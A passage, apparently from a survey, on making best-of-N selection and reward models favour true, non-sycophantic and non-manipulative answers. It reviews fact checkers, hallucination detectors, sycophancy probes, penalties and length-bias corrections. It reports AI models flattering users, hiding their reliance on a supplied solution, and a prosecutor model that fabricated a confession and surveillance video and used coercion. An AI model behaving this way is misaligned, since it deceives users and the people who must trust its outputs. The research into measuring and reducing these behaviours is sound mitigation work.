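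DeepMind's next system, Sparrow, combined a preference score with predictions about 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, drew eight candidates, four of them with search results, and returned the one with the highest value of

$$\sigma(r-\bar r)\,\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{n}q_j\Big)^{1/n}.$$

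Here $\bar r$ is the average preference score and $q_j$ is the predicted probability that rule $j$ has been followed. The $n$-th root makes the formula lenient, even though it multiplies by the rule scores. If an answer has a 1% chance of following one rule and certainly follows the other 22, it keeps $0.01^{1/23}$, or 82%, of its score. It then beats a fully compliant answer with an average preference score if its own preference score is about half a point higher. On a logarithmic scale the formula is a weighted sum, so a high preference score can make up for a broken rule.

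People judged 68% of Sparrow's evidence-backed answers plausible and supported by the evidence when each was selected from two candidates, and 78% when each was selected from eight. People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time.

### Supported by a source, but false

GopherCite did no better than earlier models on the truthfulness measure of TruthfulQA, the set of questions about misconceptions. Menick and colleagues explain that an answer can be supported by a document and still be false, since the document may be describing a fictional world. They did not screen out unreliable websites, and the reward model received only the quotation, not the surrounding page. A "Yes" to the Great Wall question could pass such a check if it came with an exact quotation from an inaccurate travel blog.

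Sparrow had the same weakness. Its training did not reduce violations of the rule against medical advice, and Glaese and colleagues suspect this is partly because the web often supplied convincing support for such answers. They also fact-checked 100 ordinary conversations themselves and rated around 80% of the factual replies true or mostly true, but only 63% fully true.

Another gap in LaMDA's training data was that Thoppilan and colleagues did not look up a claim if three crowdworkers all said they knew it to be true. They treated such claims as common knowledge, which could easily include widely shared myths.

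### Checking each claim against documents

Newer checkers split an answer into separate claims. VeriScore, for example, extracts the verifiable claims, searches for evidence on each, and has a model decide whether the evidence supports it. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses VeriScore to measure factual accuracy. The share of supported claims can serve as the truth estimate, but an answer with 19 correct details and one serious falsehood scores 0.95, which is above most thresholds.

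Requiring every claim to pass solves this problem but penalizes detailed answers. If the checker passes 98% of true claims and its errors are independent, an entirely true answer with three claims passes 94% of the time, while one with 20 claims passes only 67% of the time. Selection would therefore favor short answers even when the longer ones are entirely true.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) keeps errors from accumulating by checking the whole answer at once. It scores an answer 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. A false claim therefore passes if none of the documents mentions it.

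They used this score for reinforcement learning, which cut the rate of false claims in long answers by 39.3%. The training lowered performance on a general test of answer quality by only 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for training on VeriScore. Luo and colleagues found much less benefit from the same method, which raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 65.6 to 65.8 on their combined measure of accuracy and helpfulness. Neither paper tested its checker for choosing among candidates. The best evidence for that use is still the trivia experiment by Peng and colleagues, in which adding correctness checks to a reward model improved best-of-32 selection.

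### Detectors and confidence estimates

A hallucination detector estimates where an answer goes wrong without looking anything up. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to estimate the probability that each token is part of an error. To test their 8-billion-parameter detector as a selector, they drew ten new solutions to each of a set of mathematics problems that GPT-4o-mini had answered wrongly, and compared several rules for choosing among them.

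| Rule for choosing among ten solutions | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Most frequent final answer | 25.8% |
| Lowest average error probability | 31.8% |
| Lowest average over the worst tenth of tokens | 34.3% |
| Lowest error probability on any single token | 35.2% |
| Perfect selector | 56.4% |

For 43.6% of the problems, all ten solutions were wrong, so no selector could have picked a correct one. When at least one was right, the best rule picked a correct solution 62% of the time. That rule is odd because it uses only the token the detector rates most reliable and ignores any errors the detector found. The rule based on the lowest-rated tenth of tokens has a clearer rationale and did almost as well.

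The detector was trained on mathematics and was less accurate elsewhere. Its score for locating errors fell from 65 out of 100 on GPT-4o-mini's mathematics to between 41 and 49 on its computer code, and to 41 on mathematics written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Training on code as well raised the code scores to 70 or more. Min and colleagues study reasoning errors and leave false beliefs about the world to search tools, so their results provide little evidence about questions like the one about the Great Wall.

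The truth estimate could also come from the base model's own confidence, provided it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. Luo and colleagues used VeriScore's verdicts to train models to label each step of their reasoning as more or less reliable. The models also learned to leave unreliable material out of the final answer. This training raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on their combined measure from 65.6 to 70.6. They did not use the labels to select among candidates, although a developer could. Filtering candidates by these labels would need no search at run time, but a model that is confident in a myth could label it reliable.

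### Evidence about how the model reached its answer

A correct answer can come with a false account of how the model found it. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model algebra problems with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use that solution. Best-of-16 selection raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that mentioned using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. With an unrelated solution in the book, accuracy under the same selection was 15 points lower, so the model had been relying on the correct one. A check of only the final answers would pass most of these responses.

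The reward model could not detect this reliance from the text alone, so Ferreira and colleagues ran each prompt again without the solution. If the language model then got the answer wrong, they added a sentence to its original response to disclose that it had used the solution, and the reward model scored the longer version. This closed 41% of the accuracy gap between selection with and without access to the solution. In a second test, on gender stereotypes, the same method closed 71% of the corresponding gap. A simpler version that did not require knowing the right answer closed only 9% of the first gap and 32% of the second. Both versions require knowing in advance which part of the prompt to remove, which is easy in an experiment but hard in ordinary use.

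### What a checker's mistakes do

Suppose a checker passes 95% of true answers and 10% of false ones. If a share $p$ of the base model's answers are true, the share of true answers among those that pass is

$$\frac{0.95\,p}{0.95\,p+0.10\,(1-p)}.$$

On an easy question, where 70% of the candidates are true, this comes to 96%. On a hard question, where only 5% are true, it is 33%. The checker is equally accurate in both cases, but the hard question has 19 false answers for every true one, and the checker passes a tenth of them.

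The table shows what happens on the hard question if the system says "I don't know" when no candidate passes, assuming that the proxy score is unrelated to truth among the candidates that pass.

| N | True answer | False answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 9.5% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 15.3% | 30.6% | 54.1% |
| 16 | 30.5% | 61.0% | 8.5% |
| 64 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0.0% |

At N = 16, at least one candidate passes 91% of the time. With more candidates, the system gives more true answers, but for each additional true answer it also gives two additional false ones where it would otherwise have given no answer.

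Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove that if a checker passes some false answers, accuracy cannot rise above a fixed ceiling as N grows. If it only rejects some true ones, they prove that accuracy still approaches 100%, but more slowly. For example, a checker that passes half of all true answers and no false ones would let the system answer the hard question 33% of the time at N = 16 and 80% at N = 64, and every answer it gave would be correct.

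Existing checkers often make the more harmful kind of error, which is to accept something wrong. Agrawal and colleagues study process reward models, which score each step of a solution. One such model, Qwen-PRM-7B, accepted 95% of correct steps but also 69% of incorrect ones. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this partly to training data in which 73% of the steps are correct, although only 14% of the full solutions are. Their training method reduced the share of incorrect steps accepted to 47%. If a checker accepted whole answers at Qwen-PRM-7B's rates, only 7% of the accepted answers to the hard question would be true, compared with 5% before checking.

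Easy questions are also at risk, because the 96% applies to a randomly chosen answer among those that pass, not the one with the highest proxy score. In the worst case, the reward model ranks every false answer above every true one, so the system returns a false answer whenever at least one passes the checker. On the easy question, this would happen 3% of the time at N = 1, 11% at N = 4 and 39% at N = 16. To keep the rate at N = 16 below 5%, the checker could pass only about 1% of false answers. The threshold therefore needs to become stricter as N grows, especially where the reward model favours a particular kind of falsehood.

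All these figures are based on the assumption that the checker's errors are independent from one candidate to the next. But if the retrieved documents contain the myth about the Wall, every candidate that repeats it may pass.

### When to say "I don't know"

A developer can make abstention more reliable by counting how many candidates pass the checker described above. With 16 candidates, about 11 pass on the easy question and two on the hard one. If the system answers only when at least five pass, it still answers the easy question more than 99.9% of the time, but the hard one only 7% of the time instead of 91%. It also loses nearly all of its correct answers to the hard question, which it would otherwise have given 30% of the time. Counting doesn't help with a myth that the checker also accepts, since most candidates may then pass.

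Too much abstention makes a system useless. When Luo and colleagues tested a method that either answers in full or declines, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on their combined measure fell from 65.6 to 30.2. Part of this drop occurs because the measure scores a refusal as zero. Even so, removing the doubtful claims from a long answer often makes more sense than withholding the whole answer.

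A reward model can also discourage abstention. If "I don't know" is one of the candidates, the reward model has to rank it, and labellers may prefer a confident guess. GopherCite avoided this by adding the phrase after selection. Alternatively, training can teach a model to abstain. Chen and colleagues' method reduced wrong answers on PopQA's short factual questions by 44.4%, largely because the model declined to answer more often. When told to guess, it was about as accurate as before, so the training had not simply erased its knowledge.

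### The cost of checking

Checking 16 answers with 20 claims each requires 320 searches and verdicts. A system with a simple gate can avoid most of this work by ranking the candidates and checking them from the top down until one passes. This selects the same answer as checking them all. If the proxy score is unrelated to truth, the system checks an average of 1.4 answers on the easy question and 6.4 on the hard one. The counting rule needs more checks because it cannot stop at the first candidate that passes.

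The amount of computation also depends on the kind of checker. Chen and colleagues report that they could process two to four times as many answers by reading each answer in one pass as by checking it claim by claim. Min and colleagues' detector needs even less computation because it doesn't search or generate text. Ferreira and colleagues' method needs the base model to generate more responses to an altered prompt.

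### True answers that mislead

Candidate 5 says that astronauts have photographed the Great Wall from space. This is true of photographs taken from low orbit with a telephoto lens, but a parent who asked about the Moon would probably take it as a yes. The full explanation scores only 0.2 higher, so the gate would have returned candidate 5 if the reward model had scored it slightly higher.

Even an accurate checker cannot prevent this if it tests only the stated claims. The developer could instead have a second model answer the user's question based on the candidate, then check that answer. Given candidate 5, the second model might well answer that the Wall is visible from the Moon, in which case the candidate would fail. This test would also reject a vague answer that left the question open, which a claim checker would pass.

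## How can flattery and manipulation be penalised?

A developer can measure flattery or manipulation in each candidate answer and subtract a multiple of that measurement from the proxy score. This requires a detector that can tell flattery from justified agreement, and a decision about how heavily to weight the penalty. A truth check doesn't stop flattery or manipulation, because an answer can flatter or pressure a user without stating anything false.

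### A sycophancy detector inside the reward model

When a reward model processes an answer, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The last layer condenses them into the proxy score, which leaves out some of the information they hold. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe to recognise sycophantic answers from these activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum, $S=w\cdot h+b$, where $h$ is the list of activations. A positive $S$ marks an answer as sycophantic.

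Papadatos and Freedman trained the probe on about 400 labelled examples of four kinds. In one kind, the assistant agrees or disagrees with a user's opinion about language research. A probe trained only on these examples flagged every kind of agreement, and would have penalised a model for agreeing that the Earth is round. They therefore added film reviews that the user describes as positive or negative, and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong. The other two kinds were open questions, such as whether we should agree that 2 + 2 = 5 if it makes someone happy, and comments on poems that the user liked or disliked. The probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly.

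The corrected score is

$$\hat R=R-\lambda S.$$

To set $\lambda$, Papadatos and Freedman drew 32 comments on each poem in a set and measured how much $R$ and $S$ varied between comments on the same poem. They chose the $\lambda$ that made the average standard deviation of $\lambda S$ 0.75 times that of $R$, so the original score still counts for more.

Suppose the original and sycophancy scores are normally distributed and uncorrelated, with spreads in exactly this ratio. With this weight, the corrected score has a correlation of 0.8 with the original score and −0.6 with the sycophancy score. The best of 32 candidates would then be 1.2 standard deviations below average on sycophancy and 1.7 above average on the original score, compared with 2.1 under plain selection. If sycophantic answers tend to get higher original scores, the correction still reverses the preference for them as long as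 the correlation between the two scores is below 0.75.

### The test on 300 poems

Papadatos and Freedman tested the correction on feedback sycophancy by having the language model OpenChat-3.5 comment on 300 poems. For each poem, the user said "I really like the poem", said "I really dislike the poem", or gave no opinion. For each stated opinion, GPT-4 judged how often the comment was more positive than the one given when the user had stated no opinion. The difference between the two rates, which they call the positivity gap, is 100 points for a model that always follows the user's taste and about zero for one that ignores it.

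They selected the best of up to 32 comments with UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained partly on human preferences. As N grew, the gap widened with the plain score but narrowed with the corrected score.

The baseline was different with another reward model, the 7-billion-parameter Starling-RM. Plain selection already narrowed the gap, and the penalty narrowed it faster. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may not have learned to favour flattery, either because its training data contained no human choices or because it was too small.

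These results show that the penalty can reverse the effect of selection on tone. They are weaker evidence about truthfulness, because there is no correct verdict on a poem. One of the probe's four training sets also used the same kind of request as the test, which made the test easier. Papadatos and Freedman leave measuring any loss of answer quality to future work. Their method needs access to the reward model's activations, which a developer who rents a reward model may not have.

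### How well such probes travel

Later studies trained similar probes on language models that write answers. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes agreement with factual errors from agreement with opinions. It measures probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random sycophantic answer above a random non-sycophantic one. Every probe's AUC exceeded 0.90 on the kind of sycophancy it was trained on. On the other kind, AUC fell by 0.06 to 0.07 in Gemma-3-12B and by 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on both kinds did at least as well on each as probes trained on that kind alone, which supports training on a mixture, as Papadatos and Freedman did.

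Reading activations is also not always better than reading the text. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), probes beat classifiers that used only the text by 15.2% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but did worse than them by 8.7% in the Falcon-H1R model. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses probes to find directions for steering a model while it writes, which would change the candidate answers instead of scoring them.

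The most relevant result for selection comes from *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which trained a probe to detect sycophancy using examples of users suggesting wrong answers. The probe still worked on new questions and reworded prompts. Under other kinds of influence, such as a user wanting a particular answer or arguing for it, its pass-or-fail classifications fell to chance, although it still ranked sycophantic answers above others much better than chance.

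The evidence favours a penalty over a gate. If a new kind of pressure raises the sycophancy score of every candidate by the same amount, a gate with a fixed threshold may reject them all, while a penalty leaves their order unchanged. The evidence is indirect, though, because ranking answers well across many prompts doesn't guarantee ranking the candidates for one prompt well.

### The smallest penalty that prevents an increase

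Papadatos and Freedman chose the factor of 0.75 by judgement. Shapira and colleagues derive a weight from an explicit requirement instead: training must not make the model agree with a false belief more often than the base model does. If $A(x,y)$ is 1 when an answer agrees with the user and 0 when it corrects them, the requirement for a prompt with a false belief is

$$E_{y\sim q}[A(x,y)]\le E_{y\sim\pi}[A(x,y)],$$

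where $q$ is the trained model and $\pi$ the base model. Many models satisfy this, including the base model itself. Shapira and colleagues pick the one closest in KL divergence to what ordinary reinforcement learning would have produced, so as to keep as much of the other training as possible.

They prove that this model is the optimum for the corrected reward $r-\lambda A$, with

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\frac1\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},\qquad m_a=E_\pi\big[e^{\beta r}\mid A=a\big].$$

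Here $\beta$ is the strength of training, $m_1$ is the average exponential weight of agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the average for corrections. If $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$, training would make agreement more common. Subtracting $\lambda$ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies its weight by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$, which makes the two averages equal and returns agreement to its original rate. If $m_1$ is smaller than $m_0$, no penalty is needed. The penalty doesn't change the relative odds that training gives any two agreeing answers, or any two corrections.

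Calculating a separate $\lambda$ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that stops agreement from rising on average over prompts with false beliefs, though it could still rise on some of them. Either version needs a reliable agreement detector and a way to recognise false beliefs, since otherwise it would also penalise answers that agree with users who are right.

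Shapira and colleagues call their mitigation theoretical. They cite the poem experiment as evidence that subtracting an agreement signal works, and say that lowering sycophancy is fairly easy with a reliable detector, because the penalty targets what is being measured. They think the more important question is whether a minimal correction preserves the other benefits of preference training better than a cruder one, which they have not measured. The poem experiment doesn't answer this question, because it used a different rule for $\lambda$ and involved no false beliefs.

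### What carries over to best-of-N selection

The requirement and the idea of subtracting $\lambda A$ carry over to best-of-N selection, but the formula for $\lambda$ does not, because it assumes exponential weights and selection depends on rank. In the earlier example, half of the base model's answers agree with a false belief and score 1. The rest correct it, and one correction in twenty scores 5 while the others score 0. With $\beta=0.5$, training would raise agreement from 50% to 51.4%, and a penalty of 0.11 would return it to 50%. Best-of-4 selection raises agreement to 85%, and a penalty of 0.11 has no effect, because agreeing answers still outscore the corrections that score 0. A penalty just above 1 would cut agreement to 6%, because an agreeing answer would then win only if all four candidates agreed.

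Real scores are less clustered, so agreement would fall more gradually as the penalty rose. Raising $\lambda$ can switch the winner from an agreeing answer to a correction, but never the reverse. A developer can therefore score a large batch of answers, simulate selection at the intended N, and raise $\lambda$ until agreement returns to the base rate.

Another rule meets the requirement without any $\lambda$. The developer picks one of the N candidates at random, checks whether it agrees with the user, and returns the highest-scoring candidate that matches it in this respect. Agreement stays exactly at the base model's rate, and selection still improves quality among the answers that agree and among those that don't. However, on prompts where plain selection would have reduced agreement, this rule loses that reduction.

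Neither approach requires agreement to fall below the base model's rate. That is a weak target for models that are already highly sycophantic before preference training, like the three that Yang and colleagues studied.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's activations directly. They average the final-layer activations of answers that have a feature, such as hedging, and subtract the average for matching answers without it. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction $p$ associated with that feature. Before the reward model computes a score, they remove the part of the activations that lies along this direction:

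$$h_{\text{null}}=h-(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

If the last layer is a weighted sum $v\cdot h$, as is usual, the new score is

$$v\cdot h_{\text{null}}=v\cdot h-(v\cdot p)(p\cdot h).$$

This edit is also a penalty with $p\cdot h$ as the detector, but its weight, $v\cdot p$, comes from the reward model. It therefore removes whatever reward or penalty the model gives the feature. This suits length, which the older reward model favoured and the newer ones penalised.

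After Fein and colleagues removed the length direction, the Allen Institute's reward model scored padded correct solutions above short wrong ones 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%. Its accuracy on short solutions barely changed. Removing the hedging direction from Skywork-Llama-8B cut the average penalty for hedging a correct answer from 27.1 percentage points to 0.8. It also made the preference for directness depend more on whether the model could identify the correct answer. Before the edit, the model almost always scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged one on MMLU. Afterwards, it did so 65% of the time when it could identify that answer and 34% of the time when it could not.

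They also tested the length edit with best-of-64 selection on 807 school mathematics questions. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from the older reward model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The newer models' scores had depended little on length in this test, so the edit had little to correct.

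The edit failed for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues built a direction from answers that agreed with a user's suggestion and answers that did not. Removing it lowered agreement with wrong suggestions in 17 of 20 combinations of reward model and question set, but also lowered the benefit of correct suggestions in 18 of the 20. The table shows two cases for the Allen Institute's model.

| Questions | Switches to user's wrong answer, before | After | Helped by user's right answer, before | After |
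|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50.0% | 36.2% | 82.6% | 37.2% |
| School mathematics | 75.6% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 27.6% |

On mathematics, the edit made both kinds of error more common.

Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the final layer of five reward models to tell agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one. The AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. For length and hedging, it ranged from 0.81 to 1.00, and removing one direction usually brought it close to 0.5. The final layer therefore represents length and hedging mostly along a single direction each, but it hardly separates sycophancy from justified agreement, so removing the direction those two share removes some of both.

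Papadatos and Freedman's probe may face the same problem. Its 94% accuracy is an average over four kinds of example, so the probe could still make many errors on justified agreement. They also kept only film reviews that a small Llama model could classify, so their reward models could probably detect when the user was wrong. Their probe reads a middle layer, where the distinction between justified and unjustified agreement may be clearer. But the poem test could not show whether the penalty also discouraged agreement with users who were right.

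### What counts as manipulation

Measuring manipulation requires a list of what a speaker may not do. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) extended an existing list to 42 persuasion strategies. They treat 31 as acceptable and the other 11 as either distortive or coercive.

| Kind | Strategy | What the speaker does |
|---|---|---|
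| Distortive | False information | Presents invented facts as evidence |
| Distortive | Misrepresentation | Distorts a real piece of evidence |
| Distortive | False promises | Offers rewards that will never come |
| Distortive | Rumours | Treats gossip or hearsay as established |
| Coercive | Belief coercion | Dictates what the listener should believe or decide |
| Coercive | Authority impersonation | Gives orders in the voice of an official |
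| Coercive | Procedural manipulation | Misstates the rules, such as who has to prove what |
| Coercive | Threats | Uses threatened consequences as pressure |
| Coercive | Social punishment | Uses group pressure to force conformity |
| Coercive | Creating dependency | Makes the listener reliant and easier to control |
| Coercive | Discouragement | Undermines the listener's confidence |

The acceptable strategies include appeals to guilt and fear, time pressure, and small cues that work without the listener noticing. Many people would call some of these manipulative, so the counts below are based on a fairly narrow definition of manipulation.

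### Training a prosecutor to persuade

Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning, not best-of-N selection. They turned 1,221 criminal trials at London's Old Bailey from 1674 to 1913 into persuasion games. One language model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. Another played a juror and gave a probability of guilt after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was the change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The main prosecutors were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 1,121 cases and tested on the other 100.

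A separate language model checked each argument for the 11 strategies. To find false information, it compared the argument with the numbered list of evidence and flagged any specific fact, such as a named witness or a document, that was not on the list. It did not count inferences, even weak ones. Computer science doctoral students reviewed its verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. They saw the verdicts before judging, which may have raised that figure.

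After 100 training steps, a stubborn juror who started at a 10% probability of guilt moved by 0.86 on average. Before training, the average was 0.49 for the smaller model and 0.37 for the larger. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six, and the number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by over 25%. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the prosecutor invented a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a public house. The models also behaved this way in games they had not trained on, in which they sold houses or gave nutrition advice.

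The set-up made fabrication unusually effective because the juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so an invented confession counted as much as a real one. In the experiments with people described earlier, by contrast, telling a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive. Even in the juror games, logical argument was among the strategies associated with the largest changes in belief across 8,800 games, along with misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information.

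### Guidance, clean examples and penalties

Wei and colleagues then compared ways to make the prosecutors persuade fairly. Adding definitions of the allowed and forbidden strategies to the prompt reduced the use of forbidden ones by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one before any reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on 614 games in which GPT-5.4-mini had used no forbidden strategy reduced it by 45% and 16%, respectively. Both models returned to forbidden strategies once training rewarded only the change in belief. Sometimes they listed these strategies as forbidden in their written reasoning but still used them in their arguments.

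Penalties lasted better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden strategy the auditor found, and trained for 200 steps. Combining penalties with guidance in the prompt and clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini gave the best balance.

| Method | Misaligned strategies (4B / 8B) | Change in juror's belief (4B / 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance and penalties | −57% / −55% | +27% / +26% |
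| Guidance, clean examples and penalties | −72% / −61% | +31% / +49% |

The combined method brought the small models to about the same balance of persuasion and fairness as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Clean examples that the small models had written themselves added little. The penalties reduced coercion more than distortion.

Teaching the models to recognise fabrications made them nearly perfect at spotting invented claims, but they used almost as many forbidden strategies as before.

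### Using the same measures to rank candidates

Nobody has shown that this combination works for best-of-N selection, but each part has a counterpart there. Guidance and clean examples would change the base model, which would improve the candidates. Selection does not change the model's parameters, so it cannot weaken the resulting habits as reinforcement learning did. But if the remaining violations score highest for persuasion, selection will favour them, so a penalty or a gate is still necessary.

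The penalty used by Wei and colleagues has two weaknesses as a ranking rule. A fabrication that raises the juror's belief by 0.4 still improves the candidate's score, because the penalty is only 0.3. The auditor also records only whether a strategy appears, so an argument with six invented facts gets the same penalty as an argument with one. A developer could penalise each fabricated claim, or reject any candidate that contains one.

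Auditing is easier in a trial game, where a numbered list defines the available evidence, than in ordinary conversation. In conversation, the auditor would have to search for sources, which raises the problems described in the previous section. The check for coercion is easier to transfer because a reader can often recognise a threat or an order from the text alone. The auditor also asks about each of the 11 strategies separately, so 16 candidates would require 176 verdicts.

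### The detector as another proxy

A penalty combines the reward model's score with a second imperfect score, and selection can exploit the errors of both. Suppose 40% of a base model's answers flatter the user and outscore all the others, and a detector catches 95% of them. A large enough penalty ranks the caught answers below all the others. The undetected flattering answers, 2% of the total, keep their high scores, so best-of-N returns one of them 8% of the time at N = 4, 28% at N = 16 and 73% at N = 64. From N = 26 onward, the selected answers flatter more often than the base model's.

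Shapira and colleagues accept this objection, noting that agreement is often implicit or a matter of framing, so any practical detector will be noisy, and optimising against it risks exploiting its systematic errors. Papadatos and Freedman acknowledge that probes can be brittle. As partial reassurance, they show an answer about staying true to one's values in which the probe gave its least sycophantic scores to words such as "authenticity" and "integrity". One example is weak evidence of how the probe behaves on the highest-scoring of many candidates.

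Wei and colleagues have stronger evidence, although the auditor that supplied the penalties also measured the improvement. The games their reviewers checked included some from models trained with penalties, and the improvement carried over to a different juror model and to the house and nutrition games. The penalties reduced distortion less than any other kind of manipulation.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model new ways to get past a detector. Best-of-N selection avoids this because it can only choose among answers the base model already writes.

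## How can one tell whether a correction worked?

A correction has worked if users get better answers. Showing that the reward model no longer favours long or flattering answers does not prove this. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that unwanted features tend to occur together, so weakening the reward for one can push selection or training towards another, an effect they call reward bias substitution.

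A penalty on length, for example, discourages hedging, because hedges take up words, and so makes answers sound more confident. It could also favour sycophancy on prompts where answers that agree with the user tend to be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt.

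### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Their main demonstration used reinforcement learning, not best-of-N selection. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against the Skywork-Llama-8B reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens. They did four training runs at each setting.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
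| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer comes with more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA's open questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. Confidence and TriviaQA accuracy did not change when the model was trained without the penalty, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes in both. The penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy. The experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy, since shorter answers may also have reduced accuracy by giving the model less room to reason.

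### What happened under best-of-N selection

For best-of-N selection, Lamparth and colleagues tested two published corrections for length bias on five reward models. One fits a smooth curve to the scores as a function of length and subtracts it. The other, Fein and colleagues' edit, removes a direction from the reward model's activations.

Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, so the relevant test of a length correction is the correlation between score and length within each prompt. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the curve method appeared to work when all prompts were pooled, with the average strength of the correlation falling from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, it overcorrected the four newer reward models, which now tended to score shorter answers higher. For three of them, the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. On school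 mathematics problems, all five reward models tended to score longer answers higher, and in the four newer ones this correlation was also stronger than before.

The effects on quality were mixed. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points in one case. The activation edit still improved results for four of the five reward models. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure confidence in these tests, so the failures could be overcorrection or substitution. They have shown a shift from length to confidence only in reinforcement learning.

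### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the question

Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of answers, as RewardBench 2 does. Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers cannot reliably use any score computed from such a set to distinguish a bias that is gone from one that has moved, even if they know the true quality of every test answer. The score is the same whichever base model the developer later uses, but the effect of the correction depends on which features occur together in that base model's answers. In the proof, the same correction to the same reward model gives identical test results but leads to four different outcomes with four base models.

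The proof uses the exponential rule of reinforcement learning, but the same problem arises in best-of-N selection. Suppose a reward model scores an answer by adding its length, confidence and true quality, and a correction removes the length term exactly. Each feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Base model A's longer answers tend to be worse (a correlation of −0.5). Base model B's longer answers tend to be better (+0.5) and less confident (−0.5). The features are otherwise uncorrelated. The table shows how far best-of-16 selection moves each feature from the base model's average, in standard deviations.

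| | A, before correction | A, after | B, before correction | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.62 | −0.62 | +1.02 | 0.00 |
| Confidence | +1.25 | +1.25 | +0.51 | +1.25 |
| True quality | +0.62 | +1.25 | +1.53 | +1.25 |

The correction doubles model A's gain in quality. For model B, it reduces the gain and more than doubles the shift towards confidence. A fixed test set would give the same result for both models.

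Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer can tell these outcomes apart by comparing the optimised answers before and after the correction, tracking both true quality and the other unwanted features.

| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Bias removed | Improvement with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias moved |
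| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias moved, with harm |

This proof is short because these measurements define the categories. The developer still needs a trustworthy measure of quality and a complete list of features. If the list omits confidence, the developer will miss a shift towards more confident answers. Averages can also hide changes, for example when some answers become more confident and others less.

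The negative result has a partial exception. If the test answers come from the base model itself, a developer can reweight them to estimate what selection would return, as with the covariance identity earlier. This amounts to testing on selected answers, and it works only if the sample contains enough of the highest-scoring ones.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for correcting bias and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. With five methods, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appeared only in the new tests. Another twelve improved the optimised answers, but their developers did not report the side effects needed to judge the correction. For the remaining thirteen, the change in quality after optimisation was not measured. None of the developers had measured confidence in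 the optimised answers. Many of these methods may still work, but the published results are not enough to confirm it.

### Agreement across prompts and within a prompt

Developers often use a language model as a judge, either to measure quality or to choose among candidates, and they commonly check it by correlating its scores with reference scores over a whole dataset. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example of how this check can mislead. Four candidates have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge gives them all the same top score. Selection then picks at random and gets an average quality of 0.74 instead of 0.90. The judge's overall correlation can still be high if it gives high scores on easy prompts and low scores on hard ones.

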